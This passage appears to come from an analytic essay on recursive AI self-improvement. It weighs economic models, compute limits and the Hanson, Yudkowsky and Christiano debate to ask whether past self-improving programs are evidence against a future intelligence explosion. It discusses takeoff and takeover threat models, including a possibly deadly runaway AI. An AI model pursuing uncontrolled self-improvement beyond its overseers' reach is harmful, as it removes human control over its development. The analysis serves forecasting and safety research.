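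Cost matters more for large language models, because nobody can afford to test thousands of candidates at full size. Programs test them on small systems instead, and some of the gains disappear on large ones. Poor transfer also kept VeLO from closing the loop, since it did well on small tasks but failed to train a copy of itself. But poor transfer can't be the whole explanation, because NASNet's cells transferred to a much larger dataset and k was still about zero.

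Human selection is the weakest of the six explanations. Architecture searches and the optimizers that trained one another selected their own results without a person, and their gains still did not compound. Lenat did select by hand in Eurisko, but his morning deletions probably raised its k.

Good candidates seem to become rarer as a search goes on, but how soon depends on who is searching. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4 percent each. METR estimated that each 1 percent took roughly 16 hours of human effort, most of it spent on ideas that failed, but called this estimate very uncertain. METR also set six AI models to work on a version that people had already heavily optimized. AI agents have so far made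 only small contributions.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot soon clears the low branches, so a burst of early gains is weak evidence of what will follow. But a taller robot could reach more fruit. Likewise, an agent that stops finding improvements has run out of only the ones it can reach, and people in the same contest kept finding others.

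### The limit set by partial automation

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and a program makes 50 of them go ten times as fast. Those 50 hours become 5, the project takes 55, and the overall speed-up is 1.8. In general, if a share p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work (p) | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
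|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

Most of the past programs belong in the top row of the table or above it. For example, the chip kernel that AlphaEvolve improved took about a twentieth of Gemini's training time. The limit on the overall speedup rises slowly at first and then very quickly. It rises from 2 to 10 as automation goes from 50 to 90 percent, and from 10 to 100 as automation goes from 90 to 99 percent.

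The formula assumes that the project still needs the same amount of every task, and that doing more of a fast task can't replace any of the work in a slow one. Real research is more flexible. A team that can do unlimited analysis might run fewer experiments and choose them better, in which case the formula understates the gain. It overstates the gain if people have to check the automated work, since checking is a new slow task.

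The same arithmetic can lower k inside a loop. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, split equally between two processes, and in each round AI halves the cost of the first but can't affect the second. The total falls to $75 million, then $62.5 million, then $56.25 million. The savings are $25 million, $12.5 million and $6.25 million, each half the one before, so k is 0.5 even though the AI does equally well in every round.

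Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the likely result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while the part that AI can improve still matters, then slows as the part it can't improve comes to dominate. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The team expects AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures.

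### Returns to research

Automating all the work would remove the limit in Amdahl's law, but progress could still slow if discoveries became harder to make. Whether progress slows depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software doubles in efficiency when it reaches the same performance with half the computation.

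Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of computers. When the software doubles in efficiency, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling comes sooner only if it takes less than twice as much work as the last one.

| r | Work needed for the next doubling | Researchers available | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as many | 2 times as long |
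| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as many | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 2 times as many | 0.7 times as long |

If the first doubling takes eight months, the next three take 5.7, 4 and 2.8 months when r is 2, and 16, 32 and 64 months when r is 0.5. Progress can therefore accelerate when r is above 1, provided that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done.

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be growing about threefold a year, which puts r at the threshold of 1.

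Both figures are uncertain. The estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1. Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but outsiders don't know how the companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI agents.

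The past programs can't settle the question. As a rough rule, if AI supplies only a fraction of research effort and everything else stays fixed, progress accelerates only if r times that fraction is above 1. A program that supplied 1 percent of the effort would need an r above 100. The lack of acceleration after Eurisko, NAS and VeLO therefore rules out only very large values of r. Each program also ran into diminishing returns in its own search space, but that doesn't measure r, which describes all AI software research, including the invention of new search spaces.

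### Computing as a separate limit

Human and AI researchers both need computers to run their AI experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, they might make better use of the existing chips, or they might just wait to use them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other as their relative prices change. If it is above 1, more research labor can make up for a shortage of computers, but if it is below 1, research stalls without more computers, however many AI researchers there are. In that case, software could accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the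 next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause such acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In one of two estimates, which measured raw computing, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor was 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and its share of costs grew, as one would expect if it can replace labor.

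But models were also growing, and an idea that works on a small model may need testing on a large one. So Whitfill and Wu also measured computing by the number of experiments it could run on models close in size to the latest one. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, which suggests that they could not replace it with researchers. This time the elasticity was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

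The data can't show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company and year the same number of near-full-size experiments, which is the number the second version depends on. They concede that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development computing going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

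In past programs, a new idea sometimes replaced computing and sometimes needed more of it for testing. ENAS cut the computing used in an architecture search by more than 99.9 percent by sharing weights between candidates. But the search that produced Lion needed larger tests to find out which programs would still work on larger models. The second pattern seems more relevant because acceleration would have to show up in the largest models, but that is a judgment that doesn't follow from Whitfill and Wu's numbers.

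Computing may set another limit at the training stage. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that many algorithmic improvements pay off mainly in large training runs. They illustrate an extreme case with

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where C is the model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training computing. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 20 then adds nothing until somebody buys more computers. In that world, AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms and see no benefit from them.

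### How long the loop takes

The gain factor leaves out time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis from the research organization Forethought, focuses on the generation time, which is the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. For AI, this ranges from seconds for a change to the scaffold around a language model, to months for a better pretraining method, to decades for a new chipmaking technology.

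The past programs' loops were fast enough, but they changed only a small part of what makes AI good at research. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks, or one every four hours, and the optimizers that trained one another compared candidates every three hours. According to the Forethought analysis, a fixed model is very unlikely to take off by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold. Training a better model changes much more, but each round takes months.

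Generation time also determines what kind of acceleration is possible. In Yudkowsky's example, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. Suppose, though, that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips. The doublings then take 18, 9, 4.5, 3, 3 and 3 months, and so on. Growth speeds up at first, then settles into ordinary exponential growth, though at an extremely fast 16-fold a year.

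Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the lengths of all the rounds of improvement add up to a finite total. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit, and no finite gain per round is large enough to reach infinity by a fixed date. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years, and even a small constant gain per round is enough. Nobody expects a real system to reach infinity, but the rule shows that shortening the rounds matters more for this kind of explosion than increasing the gain from each.

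Burtsev reaches a related result for loops with R above 1. Suppose R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. The effect of an extra improvement then can't double faster than about once every ten months, however much the laboratory spends. To make it double faster, the laboratory has to raise R or shorten the six-month cycle.

### Loops that feed one another

Eurisko wrote heuristics and designed chips, but those chips never made Eurisko faster. In a larger system, better software might help design better chips, which could then run more software.

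Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors linked in this way, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

For example, suppose a 10 percent advance in software raises the later pace of software progress by 7 percent and that of hardware by 4 percent, and a 10 percent advance in hardware raises the pace of hardware progress by 7 percent and that of software by 4 percent. Each sector has a feedback of 0.7 on its own, so its gains fade. If both advance together, each has a total feedback of 1.1, with 0.7 from itself and 0.4 from the other, so the gains grow. Burtsev finds the same effect among companies that learn from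 one another's work. The industry's feedback can exceed 1 even when each company's own feedback is below 1.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent it as long as tasks were automated fast enough. In Amdahl's law, automating more tasks raises p, the share of the work that is sped up, and so raises the limit on the overall speedup.

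The simulation starts from fully automated software research, which nobody has, so its six years should not be read as a forecast. The Forethought analysis also gives a reason to doubt the singularity itself. Equations of this type usually treat feedback as continuous, but if each generation takes some minimum time, the same loops would produce very fast growth without ever reaching infinity. Neither objection refutes the general point about combined loops, and past programs offer little evidence against it, because nearly all of them worked on one kind of improvement at a time. AlphaEvolve is the main exception, with gains in training, data centers and chip design, but the published gains are still small.

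### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these quantities to estimate whether AI is close to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if staff and computing stay fixed. Their condition is

$$r\times u\times 6.5>1$$

where u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between models' scores and their training computing, and implies that one more point takes about 15 percent more efficiency. If r is 1, that takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching between them would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

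The paper estimates the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point. The paper therefore concludes that feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be strengthening.

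Multiplying the three terms gives a number comparable to k. The next table shows how much that number depends on the inputs. The twofold speed-up is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, and the values of r are the low, central and high ones calculated above.

| Speed-up over 16 points | r = 0.4 | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

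Only the most favorable combination passes 1, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also describes tasks that people do, which are only part of research. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If half of the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, each of those points would have brought a 19 percent gain, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the feedback is getting stronger.

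Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 percent is best treated as a first attempt to measure something important, and as modest evidence that k was below 1 on average between early 2025 and mid-2026.

AI can contribute a lot even when k is below 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback brings a distant capability level forward from year 96 to year 74. The 9 percent estimate is therefore compatible with a large speed-up from AI.

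### What more capable AI would change

Language models have already removed most of the limits of a fixed search space. When a laboratory uses each model to help build the next, the system that proposes changes also improves, which removes the main reason k was zero in the older programs.

AI may next take over the selection that humans still do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how Claude and human researchers chose to proceed in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

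Good ideas would keep getting harder to find even with more capable AI. The AI would search better, but whether it could keep ahead of the rising difficulty depends on r. It also could not more than double the speed of a kernel that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed, and training and testing would still take some minimum time.

Some abilities are hard to improve because nobody can score them automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate on tasks with clear answers, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at research judgment or learning in unfamiliar settings. The cycle of AI improving AI might then run quickly without improving some abilities that matter for a major breakthrough. They add that progress could spill over to other abilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

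The need for large experiments is harder to classify. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from the same chips. A fixed ability of this kind does not change the model's conditions for an intelligence explosion, but one that kept improving as AI improved would ease the computing limit with every round. The programs that found VeLO and Lion had no ability that improved in this way.

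## Is the record evidence against a future feedback loop?

The record is strong evidence against the idea that any program able to modify itself will take off, but only weak evidence against a feedback loop that starts once AI does most of the research. How weak depends on what the early programs would have looked like if such a loop were possible. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about that, though all three expect AI to speed up growth enormously eventually.

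### Hanson: many small improvements

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 2008 blog debate in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, argued from the history of innovation that progress rarely comes from one big idea and usually takes a few good ideas and many details. He thought this was true of AI too, since older researchers kept recognizing "new" architectures as old ones under new names. Eurisko had an elegant design and could modify itself, but in his view it ran out of improvements because it knew too little.

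If Hanson is right, a self-improvement program should produce ordinary gains, because it supplies only a few of the thousands of pieces a field needs. He said that self-improving software already existed and "just does a lousy job of it". If such software got steadily better, no single team would pull far ahead.

Hanson's history of small innovations is an argument against one program taking off alone, but it is compatible with a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. In a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson counted four earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump was perhaps overdue, and that after it the economy would double every week to every month.

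Yudkowsky's best objection is that people made all of those innovations with unchanged brains. Farming, science and computers helped people discover more, but they couldn't use those discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. If AI systems that do research can improve themselves, the old growth curves may stop applying.

Yudkowsky argues that the pace of past technology depended on the researchers who produced it, and he compares this to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed abandoned that policy to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off changed because it had depended on the old policy.

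Hanson replied that it is too easy to invent new mechanisms, and that people should trust only those that have already worked on familiar cases. This is good advice for anyone tempted to make an exact forecast, but it doesn't justify extending an old trend when one of its causes changes. Hanson's own forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks also rests on just four cases.

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky also disputed Hanson's explanation that Eurisko had stalled for lack of knowledge. If that were the reason, he argued, Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common sense, should have gone much further, and it hadn't. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. Language models have since made his answer look more plausible, because they absorb far more knowledge than Cyc held and are much better than Eurisko at improving programs. But their architecture is also completely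 different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

### Yudkowsky: programs below the threshold

Yudkowsky once called Eurisko perhaps "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built", according to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, an online appeal to programmers. He still didn't think its failure was much of a guide to later systems.

He gave his reason in a December 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to a later summary, he argued that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or take off when applied to itself, and that progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. Such progress would require the gain factor k to stay very close to 1, and nothing obvious would hold it there.

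By 2013 Yudkowsky had distinguished three cases. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because each further improvement takes exponentially more work. For example, if w units of work produce an improvement equal to the natural logarithm of w, 1,000 units produce about 6.908. Adding that gain to the 1,000 units and starting again produces about 6.915, so reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and each round is short, because the AI can improve its own software without waiting for new chip factories.

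The gains from most past programs tapered off. Yudkowsky argues that we can learn little about a system above the threshold for self-sustaining improvement from one below it. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, where the neutron count had levelled off after every earlier adjustment. Anyone who forecast from that record alone would have expected it to level off again. Fermi expected it to keep rising because he understood what happened to each neutron, and he had calculated that the reactor would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium.

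The reactor also shows a weakness in this argument, because the total gain grows as a system approaches the threshold, and that growth is a warning. Below the threshold, the total gain is the first gain divided by 1 − k. Suppose that five successive programs each start with a gain of 10 points and have k of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. The first four level off at 12.5, 20, 50 and 100 points, and the fifth never levels off. A forecaster who recorded where each program levelled off would see a clear trend before the fifth, but a record of only whether they levelled off would show four identical failures. The warning would be absent only if a single discovery caused most of the rise in k, for example by taking it from 0.2 to 1.1.

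We can't tell from the older programs which of these patterns to expect. Most of them had a k of about zero, so k shows no trend across them.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, raises a different objection in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He writes that he can't find anything in AI research that corresponds to losing a neutron in a nuclear chain reaction. Discoveries don't disappear, so an AI that keeps finding improvements will eventually make progress, and the main question is how long each improvement takes.

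His example is an immortal Elon Musk who has replaced his brain with a computer and can tinker with it. Suppose Musk's first discovery takes a year and raises his IQ by one point. The second might take longer because the easiest idea is gone, or less time because he is slightly smarter.

Alexander is right that k leaves out time. But even an immortal Musk's progress would level off if each discovery were much smaller than the one before.

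### Christiano: mediocre before great

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version, because it is easier to build, and that this version would also be valuable enough to change the world. Christiano's test was the world economy, which currently doubles about every 25 years. He expected it to double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

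He reasoned the same way about self-improvement. He expected AI to speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, then radically, with mediocre systems arriving well before great ones. He still expected this to end in runaway growth, and Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

This view makes the record much more informative than Yudkowsky's does. If weak programs are the start of a trend, decades of programs with no sign of that trend are evidence that the loop is far off or doesn't exist.

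Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay online. Yudkowsky objected that mediocre self-improvement need not lead gradually to great self-improvement, because there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He thought mediocre systems might come first, but perhaps only a month or an hour before great ones.

The two loops take many rounds to diverge. If both gain 10 points in the first round, then after 1,000 rounds the loop with k = 0.999 has gained about 6,300 points and the loop with k = 1.001 about 17,200, less than three times as many. After 10,000 rounds, the totals are about 10,000 and 219 million. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of one round every four hours, 1,000 rounds take five and a half months. At one round every three months, which is closer to the pace of new language models, they take 250 years. A sudden takeoff can therefore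 come from a tiny increase in k only if rounds are short, and needs a much larger increase if they are long.

Yudkowsky thinks a small change in design can sometimes bring a very large change in ability. He points out that the Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer did not fly at all. His favorite example is humans and chimpanzees, whose brains share most of their design, though only humans build nuclear reactors.

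Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are looking for these improvements and will take them as soon as they can. He explains AlphaGo's sudden success similarly, arguing that too few people had been working on Go to make the intermediate improvements.

That reply is convincing when developers can see what they are looking for. It is weaker for an ability that has value only once several parts work together, because an incomplete version, like a flying machine that cannot yet fly, earns nothing. Partial research ability, however, is probably useful. Alexander points out that interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. This suggests that an AI could be useful for two thirds of AI research without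 being able to do the rest.

### Whose predictions did better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, searches the 2008–2013 debate for predictions that later events could test. "Foom" is the debaters' word for a rapid takeoff by a single AI. The reviewer judged each prediction by asking whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years.

| Question | Whose view did better | Reason |
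|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Leading systems make no use of it |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Brain copying is still far away |
| Could different AI systems easily share what they learn? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers reuse trained networks in new systems |
| Would one project's improvements help its rivals? | Hanson, who said yes | A better Transformer helps with text, speech and images |
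| Would algorithms matter much more than computing? | Hanson, who doubted it | Progress since 2012 has needed vastly more computing |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but language models learn from human writing |

Yudkowsky's clearest miss was his guess that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

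The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but some readers disagreed with individual verdicts. One objected that two language models cannot directly exchange what they know, and that developers mostly train each new system from scratch. Another agreed with Hanson about computing and large investments, but thought Yudkowsky was clearly right to expect very general AI systems.

None of these questions concerned whether one improvement would lead to a larger one, so Hanson's narrow win is not evidence that k will stay below 1. It is better evidence about the form a loop would take. If improvements spread easily and progress needs a lot of computing, a loop is more likely to run through a whole industry than through one program in a basement.

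### Can scaling laws reveal k?

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a 2022 forum post, tries to estimate k from modern machine learning. It relies mainly on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data and computing grow. Each tenfold increase in computing reduces the errors by roughly the same percentage, so equal improvements require more and more computing. The post infers from this that k is below 1. It also argues that k is unlikely to rise suddenly near human level, because the laws have held over a wide range of model sizes.

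This conclusion doesn't follow from the scaling laws alone. They relate computing to errors, but k also depends on how much a reduction in errors helps an AI do research. Suppose that ten times the computing lowers a model's errors by 10 percent. If the better model then finds algorithms that are twice as efficient, the next gain is smaller than the last, and k is about 0.3 when gains are counted in factors of ten. Under the same scaling law, k is 1.3 if the model finds algorithms that are 20 times as efficient.

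The post partly acknowledges this problem. The main uncertainty it lists is how much more computing power a model with fewer errors can obtain, and a footnote says that k may vary with the level of intelligence.

The post's other evidence is more relevant to the question. Some language models had improved by training on their own best answers, but the post reported no known work measuring what happens when this is repeated. Its guess, with 65 percent confidence, was that the gains would shrink. It also said that no automatically designed machine-learning method was in widespread use. That was too strong, since EfficientNet was already a standard image classifier. But EfficientNet didn't help anyone search for the next network, so the correction makes little difference to k.

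### Choosing the reference class

Forecasters who take the outside view of AI have reached opposite conclusions by choosing different comparisons. In Yudkowsky's account, the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared AI to the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson compared it to his four jumps in growth, and an online commenter compared it to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. Yudkowsky himself likes to cite the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers and human evolution. Christiano prefers chess programs, ships and world output, all of which improved gradually.

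Yudkowsky proposes that the outside view should be less reliable when a new case differs from past cases more than those cases differ from one another. The outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's.

By that test, the past programs are a good guide to the next architecture search but a poor one to a laboratory in which AI does most of the research. Eurisko, NASNet and VeLO differed in almost every technical detail, but each did a very small share of AI research, and people did the rest.

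Hanson fairly warned against this kind of reasoning, saying that people usually defend an inside view by explaining why the current case is an exception, and that they would do the same for AI. If every new program counts as an exception, no record of failures can matter. One safeguard is to name the relevant difference in advance and check whether it explains the old results. Here the difference is whether a program fed improvements back into the improver, and it explains those results fairly well, because the programs that did so got more out of their improvements than the programs that didn't.

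The definition of success matters as much as the choice of cases. In their July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham write that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. AlphaEvolve already meets the loosest definition because it made Gemini cheaper to train, but no system has met either of the stricter ones.

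### Counting failures

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a series of failures into a forecast. Suppose that every program has the same unknown chance p of setting off a feedback regime, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone tried. After n programs and no successes, the chance for the next program is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

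The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as a program.

| Cases counted | n | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gets "better at getting better", as of 2015 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Four kinds of program: Eurisko, architecture search, learned optimizers and language-model loops | 4 | 1/6 |
| Twenty individual programs | 20 | 1/22 |
| Every paper in a large survey | 1,250 | 1/1,252 |

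The first row uses the strict standard of Yampolskiy, who knew of no working example. The last row comes from *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It counts papers rather than programs, and it separates limited self-refinement, which is already common in industry, from open-ended self-improvement. Still, the table shows how easily a forecaster can get whatever number seems right by choosing what to count.

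A feedback loop could still happen eventually even if the next program is unlikely to produce one. Under the same assumptions, after n failures, the chance that the next m programs all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After twenty failures, the chance that the next twenty programs all fail is 21/41, so there is a 49 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

That figure isn't reliable either. Treating every value of p as equally likely means starting with a 50 percent chance that the first program takes off, and few people would have given Eurisko those odds. The rule also assumes that p never changes, although later programs had far more computing power and much better improvers.

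The largest error comes from treating the programs as independent trials. ENAS and DARTS worked in similar search spaces, and some of the same people built AutoML-Zero and found Lion. Most of the twenty programs also shared a basic limitation in that their results never fed back into the system that produced them. If one shared cause explains all twenty failures, they are closer to one trial than to twenty, and with one trial the rule gives 1/3 instead of 1/22.

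The choice of programs also biases the record. Histories include Eurisko because it won tournaments, while researchers seldom publish searches that find nothing. A list of famous programs therefore leaves out many failures and exaggerates the typical gain. Someone who instead collects only programs that "ran out of steam" will find no successes, because that criterion excludes them.

People also tend to leave out loops that worked. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and Yudkowsky notes that they could no longer design a modern chip without them. This loop has long helped sustain exponential growth. It doesn't belong in a list of programs that search for AI methods, but such a list therefore omits what may be the best example of feedback in computing. Hanson's list of growth jumps has the opposite bias, since it includes every known jump but no inventions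 that might have caused one and didn't.

The record may also have a survivorship bias. If a takeoff were as deadly as Yudkowsky expects, nobody would be left to record it, so any list people could read would contain only programs that failed to take off.

### How strongly does each view predict the record?

Whether the record is evidence against a future feedback loop depends on how likely that record would be if a loop were coming, compared with if it were not. Commenters on *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a 2022 forum post that lists cases such as architecture search and AI-designed chips, argued about this.

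One reader argued that each year of ordinary growth should move people towards a theory of steady growth, because that theory puts all its probability on ordinary growth, while a theory of fast takeoff puts some on a takeoff. Another reader replied that no believer in fast takeoff had expected such minor productivity gains to cause one already. Both were right, so the record does favor steady growth, but only weakly.

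A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the strength can vary. Call a result "ordinary" if a program produced gains that did not compound. If no loop will ever happen, let the chance of an ordinary result be 0.99 per program, which leaves a little room for a misleading one. If a loop will start once AI does most of the research, let the chance be 0.95. Assume that the programs are independent and that the two views start out equally likely. After four ordinary results, the probability of the loop is

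$$\frac{0.95^4}{0.95^4+0.99^4}=\frac{0.815}{0.815+0.961}\approx 46\%$$

The evidence has hardly moved the probability of a future feedback loop from 50 percent. But if we assume, as Christiano does, that weak programs should show early signs of a loop, and so put the chance of an ordinary result at only 0.7, the same four results reduce that probability to 20 percent.

| View compared with "no loop ever" | Chance of an ordinary result | Probability after 4 programs | Probability after 20 programs |
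|---|---|---|---|
| A loop starts once AI does most research | 0.95 | 46% | 30% |
| The same, but weak programs show early signs | 0.7 | 20% | 0.1% |
| Any program able to modify itself takes off | 0.3 | 0.8% | almost zero |

Four cases are enough to make the view in the last row very unlikely. Only a few of the programs could modify themselves or train others of their kind. The clearest examples are Eurisko, the optimizers that trained one another, STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and none of them led to runaway improvement. Minsky's 1966 prediction can still be true only if none of the four had a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

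The last column shows how much the assumption of independence can affect the probability. In the middle row, sixteen more failed programs reduce it from 20 percent to 0.1 percent. If those programs failed for the same reasons as the first four, they should hardly change it.

The result also depends on how likely someone thought a future loop was to begin with. With the 0.95 figure, four programs lower a 90 percent estimate to 88 percent and a 10 percent estimate to 9 percent. With the 0.7 figure, the same estimates fall to 69 and 3 percent.

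The choice between 0.95 and 0.7 depends on where the early signs should have appeared. A program that does 1 percent of AI research might speed up the field by about 1 percent, which is too little to show up in any measure of overall progress. An ordinary-looking trend was therefore almost certain even if Christiano is right, so the figure for the field as a whole should be close to 0.95.

Signs would be easier to see inside the programs, and a few appeared there. The optimizers that trained one another improved faster for part of their run, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained more when its agents modified themselves. The calculation counts both results as ordinary because neither led to lasting acceleration, but we would expect such results from mediocre self-improvers. The 20 percent figure therefore makes the record look worse for Christiano's view than it is.

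### Which observations would separate the views?

Neither Lenat nor Zoph and Le reported a comparison between a long run in which the improver kept changing and an otherwise identical run in which it stayed fixed. That comparison would have been the most useful evidence from the older programs.

Self-modification added 11 points to the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score over 80 rounds. That result falls between a flatline and a takeoff, which counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that such results are very unlikely. He could reasonably answer that the system never changed its language model and so was modifying only part of itself. But that answer limits his claim to complete self-improvement loops, and the record doesn't contain one.

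It would also help to know how k changes as the improver becomes more capable. Architecture searches couldn't show this because their controllers hardly changed. In STOP, scores fell with GPT-3.5, fell more slowly with Mixtral and rose with GPT-4. Christiano could point to the gradual order and Yudkowsky to the change from falling to rising, but three models are too few to decide between them. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether k rises gradually or jumps, and might provide the kind of warning that came from Fermi's reactor.

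Christiano's view implies that progress in laboratories should speed up as AI's share of the research rises. If there is a sharp threshold instead, the speed of progress should change little until people are barely involved. If Anthropic's figures for Claude's share and METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up are roughly right, they support Christiano's view, because a large acceleration came while people still supervised all the work. But METR's estimate is an average, so it can't show whether progress sped up as Claude's share rose.

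Whitfill and Cunningham think the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the loop. They write in their note for METR that the laboratories could release much more of the data needed to measure this effect.

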